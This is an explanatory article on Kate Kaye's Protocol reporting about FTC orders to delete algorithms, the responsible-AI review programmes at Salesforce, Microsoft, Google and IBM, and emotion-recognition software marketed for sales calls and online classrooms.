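# Kate Kaye's Protocol reporting on enterprise AI ethics and responsible-AI practice

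## Kate Kaye, Protocol and the reporting on deleted algorithms

Kate Kaye is a journalist and researcher in Portland, Oregon, who has spent more than twenty years reporting on what technology companies do with personal data. From the end of 2021 until November 2022, Kaye covered artificial intelligence and data as a senior reporter at Protocol, a technology news site for people who run, build or regulate tech businesses. At Protocol, Kaye wrote largely about companies that sold AI to other organisations and what they did about the harm their products might cause. This effort is usually called responsible AI, and it includes the principles, staff, reviews and tools a company uses to prevent harm from the AI it builds or sells.

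Most responsible-AI practice is voluntary. A company writes its own principles, hires the people who apply them, and can usually drop both without breaking any law, but it must obey a legal order. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reached a binding settlement with Facebook over data that the company had promised to keep private and then shared. Kaye recounted in the 2021 podcast *Kill Your Algorithm* that Facebook had to pay $5 billion after the agency decided that the Cambridge Analytica affair had breached the settlement.

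Kaye's March 2022 story for Protocol was about a newer kind of order, in which a regulator requires a company to delete models or algorithms it built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

### From advertising data to AI

Kaye covered advertising before AI. According to *Kate Kaye*, a short biography from Tech Policy Press, Kaye began reporting on data around 1999. Kaye was managing editor and staff reporter at ClickZ, a digital marketing site, and in 2009 published *Campaign '08*, a book on voter data and digital politics. In November 2012 Kaye joined Advertising Age and, according to Talking Biz News, became the main contributor to its section on the data industry. Kaye then worked at SalientMG on the public profile of technology executives, and so also saw the trade from the vendors' side. After a period of independent reporting, Kaye joined the trade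 publication Digiday, with a beat that included Google, Facebook, the data behind their advertising, and privacy regulation.

Kaye was still at Digiday for most of 2021. Her two-part podcast *Kill Your Algorithm* draws on interviews from July, August and September of that year. The first episode is about Flo, a period-tracking app whose maker allegedly passed intimate health data to Facebook and Google, and about the FTC's settlement with the company, which carried no fine. The second covers Lina Khan, who became the agency's chair that June, and the reasons a tougher FTC might fail. One reason dates to 1978, when the FTC proposed banning advertisements aimed at children. Congress responded by cutting back the agency's rulemaking powers, which still limits it.

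The move to Protocol came that autumn. Ahmed (2021), in *Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter*, announced it on 29 October.

After Protocol closed, Kaye left daily journalism. In February 2023 Biometric Update's *Prominent digital identity groups Kantara, WPF, Bitkom add leaders* reported that Kaye was to become deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Work there has since included a study of the tools that governments use to assess AI. The group's founder, Pam Dixon, said that the two had known each other for many years. Dixon also features prominently in Kaye's FTC reporting, both in the podcast and at Protocol. Their relationship is relevant to Dixon's predictions about the agency, which appear below, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong.

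### Protocol, 2020 to 2022

Robert Allbritton, then the owner of Politico, launched Protocol on 5 February 2020 to do for the technology industry what Politico had done for Washington. Its editor promised news that would "arm decision-makers in tech, business and public policy", in a launch statement that Benton (2020) quotes. The pandemic arrived within weeks. On 21 April the company laid off 13 people. Its staff page had listed 35 that morning. According to CJR's *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions* (2020), the 13 included ten of its roughly 25 reporters and editors.

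Protocol had planned to sell subscriptions and other paid products, as Politico does. It postponed them in the April memo to staff, and two years later it still only hoped to offer them. In January 2022, soon after Kaye arrived, Axios' *Protocol launches new expansion after Axel Springer takeover* (2022) reported that all of the site's revenue came from advertising, a third of which was branded content. The German publisher Axel Springer had bought Protocol along with Politico in 2021. Protocol had 40 people in the newsroom and 15 on the business side, and it planned to have about 80 in all by the end of the year. Some 200,000 people had signed up for at least one newsletter. Business, technology and policy professionals each made up roughly a third of the audience. These readers might buy an AI product, build one or write rules for it, which helps explain Kaye's subject matter.

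Protocol took in $2.1 million in 2020 and $5.4 million in 2021. It had forecast more than $13 million for 2022 but took in $4.8 million, according to Axios figures that Roush cited in *Protocol revenue was declining in 2022, below projections*. Protocol depended on advertising from the industry it covered, and technology companies were cutting their advertising at the time. Darcy reported for CNN, in *Protocol, the tech-news focused website, will shutter*, that managers told the staff on a Tuesday that the site would stop publishing that Thursday, 17 November 2022. Its roughly 60 employees stayed on the payroll until 16 December.

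### What survives of the reporting

Much of Kaye's Protocol work now survives only in reproductions, excerpts and summaries on other sites. A search for the March 2022 story on deleted algorithms, for instance, turns up the places that quoted it and not the original page. The main stories, with the dates that can be put to them, are these:

- 14 March 2022: "The FTC's new enforcement weapon spells death for algorithms", which survives in quoted passages and in a fairly full summary.
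- March 2022: a follow-up on what it would take to delete an algorithm, known from a summary.
- April 2022: stories on emotion AI, software that claims to infer a person's feelings or attention, in sales calls and in classrooms.
- 18 June 2022: "Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems". The date is the one in Monitaur's *Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems* (2022), a vendor's summary.

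Pixel Envy's blog post *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* preserves some of Kaye's sentences from the first of these. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* retells the argument at greater length. Eight days after publication, Kaye explained the case in a radio interview, Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022). The transcript is the best surviving record of Kaye's reasoning on the subject.

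### From a children's diet app to a deletion order

Kurbo was a weight-loss app from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. WW marketed it to children as young as eight, who entered details such as their meals and exercise. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The government alleged that WW had not done so. In its complaint, the FTC said that the app encouraged children to lie about their age, and that parents who did sign a child up learned too little about how the company would use the data.

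On 4 March 2022, the FTC and the Department of Justice announced a settlement that required WW to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* noted that the FTC had never before required the destruction of algorithms in a case under the children's privacy law.

The FTC had ordered the deletion of algorithms in two other cases, and Kaye's story covered all three together. The earliest was against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The FTC's final order, in 2019, covered both the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". The company had already shut down by then. It announced its closure in May 2018, although Kaye's podcast places the shutdown after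 the order.

Everalbum, the second company, was still in business. It made a photo storage app called Ever and allegedly ran facial recognition on users' pictures without their consent, then used the pictures to develop its own recognition technology. The better dates for the settlement are January 2021, when an FTC commissioner published a statement on it, and May 2021, the date given in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. The Quint dates it to late 2020. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, get express consent before applying facial recognition to anyone else's, and destroy the models it had built from users' uploads.

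Kaye's Protocol story quoted the statement by FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who pointed out that the agency had previously let companies keep technology whose value came from ill-gotten data. Chopra said that making Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" was "an important course correction".

Three orders in about three years is not many, and Kaye wrote only that the approach "could become" more routine. Dixon went further and told Kaye that the remedy was "now to be expected whenever it is applicable". EPIC's *Protocol* (2022) reproduces a narrower point from Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that COPPA explicitly protects children's data, so a breach gives the FTC clear grounds to act. No equivalent law covers everyone else. In the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases, the agency had relied on its general power against deception, so it had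 to allege that the company misled people. A firm that disclosed in its small print that it trained software on customers' photos would presumably be harder to pursue.

The Flo case shows another limit. The FTC did not make Flo Health destroy its algorithm, because users had agreed to let the company use their data to track their periods. Instead, it ordered Flo to tell Facebook and Google to destroy the data Flo had shared with them without users' consent.

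### Why the model matters more than the data

A machine-learning model starts out as a program with many adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers run examples, such as photographs of faces, through the program and adjust the numbers a little each time until the output is right often enough. The trained model works without the photographs, so a company ordered to delete only its data could comply in full and still keep the model it had collected the data to make.

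In July 2021, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter argued to Kaye for making companies delete algorithms, saying that by the end the data hardly matters compared with the tool built from it. In an article that August, quoted in Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, Slaughter and her co-authors used the words "Not worth it" to sum up the intended message to companies tempted to train AI on illegally collected data.

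It is hard to send that message with fines. Facebook's $5 billion fine was a record for the agency, but the company took in more than $70 billion that year, and critics called the penalty meaningless. Kaye told Marketplace that many people who follow these cases think companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Companies would find the loss of a model harder to dismiss, since several products may depend on it. Alysa Hutnik, a lawyer who represents technology companies, described their worry to Kaye: if the model has to go, "are you starting from scratch"? Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers writing for companies in the same position, also consider the destruction of models a very significant cost, given the millions that firms put into AI projects.

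These are the opinions of regulators, advocates and lawyers, some of whom advise on this risk for a living. Nobody in Kaye's reporting had measured whether the orders deterred anyone. A company can also rebuild its algorithm. On Marketplace, Kaye compared an algorithm to a recipe and said WW could write a new one and make it with data it had obtained fairly. The penalty is therefore the cost of lawful data and retraining, plus any business lost in the meantime. That could put a start-up with one product out of business, but it might be only an expensive nuisance for a large company with plenty of lawful data.

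### Tracing data through a model

Kaye found the question of how a company should carry out such an order the least settled, and it became the subject of the follow-up story. Engineers copy data, split it between systems and merge it with other data, so a company may struggle even to list which of its models used the tainted records. Kaye distinguished deleting a model from switching it off, which is easy and which companies often do when a feature is no longer useful.

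Pixel Envy praised Kaye's reporting but called the "death for algorithms" headline ridiculous, and asked how Everalbum could comply. Photos from people who had closed their accounts might have helped train a model that served every user. No one can remove one person's face from a trained model, because each photograph has slightly changed many of the model's numbers. The reliable method is to go back to a version from before the bad data was added, or to retrain without it.

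The Everalbum settlement covers any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which on a plain reading includes the shared model. It is less clear how much further the deletion requirement extends. According to Marketplace's summary, Kaye asked in a follow-up what should happen when a model behind a problematic dataset has also produced harmless ones, and what other companies must destroy if they have already used the illegal data. The three orders gave little detail on these questions.

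The FTC's checks on whether companies delete their algorithms are also weak. The agency requires compliance reports, but Kaye could find little beyond that. When Marketplace asked her how the agency enforces deletion, she said, "We don't really know." Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed its report in January 2022, saying it had deleted the models as ordered. Mintz (2024), a law firm's review of these cases, cites the report to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That may well be right, but the evidence is the company's own statement.

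### The remedy since 2022

Dixon's forecast held for a while. In May 2023 the FTC proposed an order against Edmodo, an education technology company, over data from pupils as young as kindergarten age. The terms included deleting any models built with that data. A similar order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops, followed in December 2023. That makes at least five such orders, counting from Cambridge Analytica.

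The FTC has since come under new leadership and become less inclined to require deletion. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. The same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive handling of data. It required no payment or deletion. The FTC's settlement with Disney is closer to the Kurbo case because both concerned children's privacy. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, more than six times what WW paid, but did not have to delete anything.

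The facts of those cases differ, and Meador also said that "all options are definitely on the table", so it is too early to conclude that the FTC has abandoned the remedy. But it was apparent in 2021 that the remedy depended on who ran the agency. Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Kaye for the podcast that 3–2 votes had been growing more common there for about ten years.

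## How Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and IBM ran responsible AI

The FTC can order a company to delete an algorithm only after the company has built it, and usually after customers have been using it for a while. A responsible-AI team can act earlier, while the product is still a proposal and easy to change. By 2021 Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and IBM all had staff for this, written principles, and some way of reviewing products. Searches by company and by ethics lead found no Protocol story by Kaye on these teams, so the evidence on them comes from company documents, other reporters and studies of people who do this work.

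The effect of an ethics review depends largely on whether the reviewers can reject a product. Reuters interviewed ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM for a story that Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). They described several cases in which internal panels had refused or restricted a product. The companies also admitted that five years earlier they had launched chatbots and photo-tagging with few safeguards and fixed the problems afterwards. So the panels had some power, though how much varied a good deal between companies.

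### Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use

Salesforce sells cloud software that other companies use to deal with their customers. Its ethics office began with a staff protest in June 2018, when employees wrote to the chief executive, Marc Benioff, asking the company to re-examine its contract with US Customs and Border Protection because the government was separating migrant children from their parents. Benioff announced the office the next month. By the end of the year Salesforce had hired Paula Goldman, from the philanthropic investment firm Omidyar Network, to run it.

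The fullest account of the office is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022). Two of its four lead authors worked for Salesforce, so it is friendly to the company. It mentions no change to the border contract.

Goldman's office started under the chief equality officer and later moved into the organisation that builds the products. By 2021 it had absorbed the AI ethics practice that Kathy Baxter, a Salesforce researcher, had been developing since 2016. The office worked from five principles (human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion), which Salesforce chose after asking all 30,000 employees to rank a longer list. Another set of principles committed the company to AI systems that are responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive.

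Salesforce employees usually raised the questions about what customers may do with its software, and could do so by email, on Slack or through a confidential portal. The ethics staff judged how much harm was likely, how soon and to whom. If no existing policy covered the case, they researched it and took a recommendation to part of an advisory council of executives, front-line staff and outside experts. The co-chief executives made the final decision. Salesforce used this process to ban customers from selling assault weapons online through its platform.

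For new features, the ethics staff tried to persuade product leaders to include an ethics review in the planning document where every Salesforce team sets its goals for the year. This could work well if the product leader was willing, but the World Economic Forum paper describes no power to block a launch if the leader was not. The ethics staff still got changes made. For example, Salesforce's marketing software now flags fields such as age, race, gender and ZIP code that could introduce bias.

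### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft relied more on written rules. The company says it set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts, in 2017 and adopted six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It then created an Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work. Natasha Crampton was the company's chief responsible AI officer.

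In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document that turns the six principles into 17 goals and lists what a product team must do to meet each one. Three of the goals only refer teams to existing company policies on privacy, security and accessibility, but the rest are quite specific.

A team starts with an impact assessment, which covers what the system is for and whom it might harm. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development begins. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever the system gains a new use, and before each new stage of release. The team also checks whether the system counts as a Restricted Use, which carries special requirements, or a Sensitive Use, which the team must report to the Office of Responsible AI.

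Before release, the team tests the system against criteria that it has largely set itself. For example, the Standard sets no limit on how much the results of software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job may differ between two groups. The team picks a maximum gap, measures the actual one, and reworks the design to shrink it. If a gap remains, the team must document any factors that justify it and publish the difference for customers, but these requirements don't oblige it to hold back the product.

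The rules on human oversight are similar. A team that misses its criteria must consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". The Office of Responsible AI decides only when a Sensitive Use brings extra quality requirements that the system can't meet. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for its purpose, the team may have to discontinue it, but it can also fix the fault, or stop advertising that use and warn existing customers.

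On paper, reviewers have the most power at the start of a project, when they can withhold approval. Close to launch, a team mostly has to give them plans and disclosures. Microsoft removed internal references and examples from the published edition, so its staff may work under stricter guidance than outsiders can see.

The best-documented decision came before this version of the Standard. Microsoft had built software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but also fake a politician's voice. Crampton told Reuters that the company's Sensitive Uses panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Euronews reported that the panel approved a full release in February 2021 on condition that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that specially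 trained staff approve each purchase.

In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text software across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft's own tests had missed the problem. When it announced the new Standard, Microsoft (2022) conceded that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It based the Standard's fairness requirements on the steps it had taken to improve the software. Microsoft also announced that it was withdrawing features that purported to infer emotions from faces.

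### Google's principles and review committees

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other businesses, wrote that the principles "rarely give us direct answers" about how to build a product.

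Several groups at Google had to interpret its AI principles. Jen Gennai founded and led the central team, Responsible Innovation, which moved into Google's compliance office in 2022. Product teams could request a review through an internal website. Cloud and the health division had their own committees, and Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes another process for consumer hardware. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, ranked above these groups.

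According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, a central review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. The central team did hundreds of reviews that year, including eleven of LaMDA, an experimental chatbot model. Google reported that most reviews ended in approval for launch if the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Reviewers also had to weigh the harm of *not* launching. That makes sense for a product like a diagnostic tool that could help patients who now go without, but it also gives every product team an argument for release.

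Of the decisions Euronews reported, the clearest case of reviewers giving up revenue was at Google Cloud. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted help using AI to decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud wanted a foothold in credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project. Its members reasoned that a system trained on past lending would risk repeating past discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until research on bias had improved, though it told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop such products one day.

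Google also held back Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. At first it blocked the model from drawing people, even in internal tests. Testers were disappointed, especially as other companies' models could draw people, so the researchers looked for a looser rule. They generated 20,000 artificial faces, found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, and allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked real. Small internal tests still showed a bias towards lighter skin and Western stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Google decided not to release the model to the public at that stage.

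### The dispute over Timnit Gebru

Google also had an AI ethics research group, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, that studied AI's harms. The group published papers and was separate from the committees that reviewed products. In late 2020, Gebru was trying to publish a paper that raised concerns about the environmental impact and biases of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

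A Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), a study of who is listened to in AI ethics, also calls it a firing.

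In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI research teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the teams after months of chaos. Days after the reorganisation, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data from its systems. The same day, the head of Google's research division acknowledged that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity" (Fortune, 2021).

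That May, Croak announced that Google would double its ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that some former team members had seen little progress on either promise.

The dispute was about research, so it doesn't prove that Google's product reviews failed. Google said in 2022 that it was withholding Imagen partly because the model inherited "the social biases and limitations of large language models". Google's reviewers could act on this concern internally, but Gebru had lost her job after insisting on publishing a similar one under Google's name.

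### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM gave the work to a board of about 20 department leaders. Its co-chairs were Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher and the company's global leader for AI ethics. IBM's published principles were that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that the technology should be transparent and explainable. Its researchers had released AI Fairness 360, a free fairness tool.

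The board was originally meant to "discuss, advise and guide" IBM's work on AI and "eventually govern" it, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a World Economic Forum paper on the company. Later descriptions give it more authority. In a staff biography, ABET, which accredits engineering courses, describes the board as responsible for decisions on AI ethics policy and practice and mentions a project office working for it. Parts of the business had their own contact for the board. Phaedra Boinodiris was the contact for all of IBM's consulting arm, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Difficult projects presumably reached the board through these contacts.

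Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined because manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was ending its facial recognition service, though it isn't clear what part the board played in that decision.

### What ethics workers could and couldn't do

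Most of these refusals became public only because the people in charge of the panels described them. Those people chose which cases to discuss, and outsiders can't tell how many doubtful products the panels approved. Jascha Galaski, of the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe, told Reuters that ethics committees might be better than any other solution if they were really transparent and independent, but added, "I don't think it's realistic."

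People with less authority give a gloomier account. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. They also found ethics hard to measure, a handicap where managers reward staff for hitting numerical targets.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) published two summaries of the research. According to Stanford HAI, ethics teams had to build relationships with product managers to get anything done, and some products launched without their input. Stanford HAI's policy brief (2023) adds that ethics workers had to raise problems but had no authority to make colleagues change the product. One said that calling loudly for "more brakes" on AI development "was a risky thing to do". Frequent reorganisations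 also cut them off from the colleagues they relied on.

These findings come from one interview study, which can't show how common the problems were at any particular company. They fit Salesforce rather well, where ethics staff had to persuade product leaders to schedule a review. Microsoft's Standard looks like a partial remedy, since it requires an impact assessment and teams need approval before they start. But the assessment is useful only if teams answer it well, and engineers need help working out what a principle such as fairness means for what they are building.

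### Microsoft breaks up its Ethics and Society team

At Microsoft, the Ethics and Society team's job had been to show colleagues how to apply the principles from the Office of Responsible AI, and to write rules where none existed. A former member recalled that colleagues would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, the team had recently been working on the risks of adopting OpenAI's technology.

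Microsoft's AI ethics team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* says a Microsoft vice-president reportedly assured the remaining staff that their jobs were safe. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) recounts that they learned they were losing their jobs on a Zoom call on 6 March 2023. The cuts were part of 10,000 job losses across the company.

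Schiffer and Newton (2023) first reported the layoffs in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Current and former employees told them that Microsoft now had no dedicated team to tie its AI principles closely to product design, just as it was rushing to release AI tools to the public. Microsoft replied that it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI. It praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI were now accountable for putting the principles into practice.

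A central team of seven can't follow every product at a company of Microsoft's size, and engineers who treat harm as their own problem will catch things that a visiting reviewer won't. But product teams also have launches to deliver, which is the conflict the interview study describes. Microsoft kept the office that writes the rules but lost the specialists who helped engineers apply them. It is hard to judge whether the product teams made up for that loss without knowing how many of their members work on responsible AI and whether those people can delay a release.

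Fortune (2023) reported that other technology companies were shrinking their ethics teams in the same period. A Google spokesperson disputed a newspaper's claims about cuts at Google, saying responsible AI "remains a top priority" and that the company was still investing in its teams.

### Where the programmes stand in 2025–2026

Goldman still has the same job at Salesforce, and SXSW London's 2026 speaker biography, *Paula Goldman*, also lists her as an executive vice-president of product. This keeps the ethics office close to the people who build the products, as it has been since its move, and makes the head of ethics a senior member of the organisation whose products her staff review.

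A Microsoft web page still listed Crampton as chief responsible AI officer in September 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* calls the Standard the "cornerstone" of the company's governance. In Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Crampton and a colleague wrote that they would work on "more flexible and agile" ways of managing risk to keep up with the pace of AI.

IBM's board is now the IBM Responsible Technology Board and covers other emerging technologies as well as AI. Montgomery has apparently left the company, since IBM's *Christina Montgomery* describes her work there in the past tense. Rossi is now global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, according to The Female Quotient's *Francesca Rossi*.

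Google has changed the most. In early 2024 its Responsible Innovation team lost its leader, as OODA Loop reported, and Google began to restructure the team. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an anonymous repost of the same news story, reports that Google moved 90% of the team's roughly 30 people to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of its services. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form, but some employees said nobody had told them how reviews under the AI Principles would work from then on. In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance.

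## Emotion AI in sales calls and classrooms

In April 2022, Protocol ran two stories about emotion AI a few days apart. One was about software whose makers say it can read customers' feelings on sales calls, and the other was about similar software for online classes. Some of the software was on sale and some was still a research project, so the companies had time to change or drop it.

The classroom story carried Kaye's byline and the date 17 April, according to Touretzky's mailing-list message *interesting article on computer vision for classroom surveillance* (2022). A full copy survives in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, as Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022). The sales story survives only in part, in an unsigned repost, *Companies are using AI to monitor your mood during sales calls*. The repost breaks off before the section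 on Zoom, but other outlets summarised the rest.

### What Uniphore and Sybill sold

Uniphore makes software for customer service and sales conversations. On 1 March 2022, shortly after raising $400 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, it launched a test version of Q for Sales, which was meant to help salespeople in virtual meetings by monitoring the buyers. Tim Harris, Uniphore's director of product marketing, told Protocol that it was "very hard to build rapport" in such meetings.

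According to Uniphore, the program finds each face in the video, places 200 landmark points on it and measures the expression. It also analyses each speaker's tone and transcribes the speech to look for important moments. It sorts emotion into eight kinds: happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, confusion, sadness and neutrality.

During the call, the seller saw moving gauges for sentiment and engagement next to the customer's picture. In Protocol's example, the readings might rise when the seller mentioned a feature and fall when the price came up. Q also combined readings for everyone on the buying side across all meetings so far into what Uniphore called the "emotional state of a deal". Harris said the company did not compile profiles of individuals.

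Q also scored the sellers. Uniphore (2022) promised each of them a dashboard of their own emotional performance, and its help pages describe a politeness measure based on speech and tone of voice. In the launch announcement, chief executive Umesh Sachdev said, without citing a study, that every dollar invested in emotional intelligence brings in six dollars of sales. When Raconteur looked into the products that May, Uniphore and its competitor Sybill were still studying whether their software improved sales.

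Sybill's chief executive, Gorish Aggarwal, preferred the term "behaviour AI". The software looked for visible actions such as nodding and smiling, so that a seller could find the parts of a recording that had held people's attention. Protocol reported that both companies aimed to monitor calls in real time. Aggarwal claimed up to 95% precision in detecting a nod. A nod is much easier to check than an emotion, since anyone can see it in the video. But a seller wants to know whether the customer is interested, and people also nod out of politeness.

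Q worked only if the customer and the seller had both agreed to recording. Agreeing to a recording isn't the same as agreeing to emotion analysis. In *New AI Analyzes Your Mood And Instructs Salesperson*, Dunhill (2022) thought it unlikely that sellers would have to disclose the software. According to USC Annenberg, Sachdev said companies must disclose the technology and ask permission before using it. Sybill notified people that it was recording the call and taking notes, but didn't mention AI unless its customer chose to.

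### What Zoom had released and what it planned

On 13 April 2022, Zoom launched Zoom IQ for Sales (Zoom, 2022), an add-on that cost $79 per user per month, according to GZ Consulting's *Zoom IQ for Sales*. It processed transcripts after meetings ended (Mitchell, 2022, *Zoom Launches a Conversational Analytics Solution*).

Innovation Village's *Zoom introduces Zoom IQ for Sales* describes how the scoring worked. The engagement score depended on how talking time was divided, how long people took to respond and how often the customer spoke. A separate sentiment score measured positive and negative words and phrases. The software also counted the seller's filler words and checked whether the seller waited for an answer after asking a question.

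None of this requires a camera, and it is very different from detecting fear in a customer's face. It still counts as emotion AI in the broad sense because it infers an attitude from words, and Zoom itself advertised that it could measure the "emotional tone" of conversations.

Zoom was also considering something closer to Uniphore's product. According to Tech Brew's *Zoom could soon add controversial emotion recognition features to its platform*, which summarises the missing part of Protocol's story, Zoom was researching how to include emotion recognition in future products and cited studies to Protocol that suggested some progress in the field.

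### How Intel's classroom system worked

Classroom Technologies sells Class, virtual-school software that runs on top of Zoom. Its investors included Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of Salesforce, which had an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Co-founder Michael Chasen told Kaye that teachers had found it hard to engage students online during the pandemic. Classroom Technologies planned to test an Intel system meant to detect when a student was bored, distracted or confused. It wasn't paying Intel for the test.

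To build the system, Intel's researchers used laptops with 3D cameras to collect data from students in real classroom sessions. They hired psychologists to watch the videos and categorise the emotions they detected in the students' expressions. The researchers used data only if at least two of three labellers agreed on the category. These labels were the "ground truth" that the model learned to reproduce.

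In an online class, the system would combine images from the student's own camera with information about what the student was working on, since a frown might mean something different during a hard problem than after a finished one. It would then estimate the student's state and report it to the teacher, who could offer help or change the material. Sinem Aslan, an Intel research scientist who helped develop the system, described the goal as "one-on-one tutoring at scale".

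The companies hadn't yet decided how the system would fit into Class. Chasen expected to evaluate it with a college that was already a customer, and said he didn't think the technology had "fully reached its maturity yet".

### Why agreement and trust don't establish accuracy

Intel's labels record what psychologists thought a student's face showed. If two psychologists label a student bored, they may be right, or they may share a mistaken idea of what boredom looks like. Both could mislabel a student who listens closely with a blank expression. Kaye's story mentions no check against what the students said they were feeling.

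Agreement by two out of three people is also a low bar. With only two labels to choose from, at least two of the three will always agree. If they pick at random from three labels, at least two will match 78% of the time. Protocol didn't report how many labels Intel's psychologists could choose from, so it is hard to know how much the rule filtered out.

Any footage filtered out was ambiguous, and a live class presumably contains plenty of ambiguous moments. A model could therefore do well on faces that psychologists agree about and much worse on the rest. Nese Alyuz Civitci, a machine-learning researcher at Intel, called the differences between the states "really tiny" and found them hard to identify.

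Aslan said Intel's researchers assessed the models on how useful they were and how far a teacher could trust them, rather than on whether they matched students' actual emotions. The researchers had tried the system in a physical classroom, and one teacher reported catching "emotional challenges" that would otherwise have been a surprise, according to an Intel document.

That is decent evidence that some teachers would use the system, but teachers could easily come to trust an inaccurate one. A teacher who gets an alert about a confused student will probably ask the student about it, and most students can name something they are unsure of, so the alert seems correct. The teacher doesn't hear about confused students the system missed. A better test would compare the alerts with what students report at that moment, or with their answers to a short quiz.

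Angela Dancey, a senior lecturer in English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Kaye that she asks students to write down their "muddiest point", the idea they are still struggling with, and then goes over it with the class. This way she doesn't have to infer their understanding from their faces, which don't help her much even in person because undergraduates rarely show that they haven't understood.

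Uniphore's validation had the same weakness as Intel's labels. The company compared its software's findings with the judgments of people who had watched the videos. That comparison can show that the software agrees with observers, but not that the observers were right.

### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

In a 2019 review of research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial expressions have limited reliability as a guide to feelings, according to TechTarget's *Privacy groups urge Zoom to abandon emotion AI research*. A scowl can signal anger, confusion or concentration, and expressions vary with culture and circumstances. Barrett told Raconteur that the findings "call into question the scientific justification" for some emotion AI.

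Uniphore defended its product by arguing, roughly, that an AI system with limited reliability can still provide some information. Patrick Ehlen, its vice-president of AI, told Raconteur that no AI system can read someone's internal emotional state with a high degree of accuracy. He thought the technology too unreliable for "very big, critical decisions", but useful for noticing when a finance chief on a crowded video call seems interested. A weak signal might well be good enough for that, because the seller can follow up with a question and a wrong guess does little harm.

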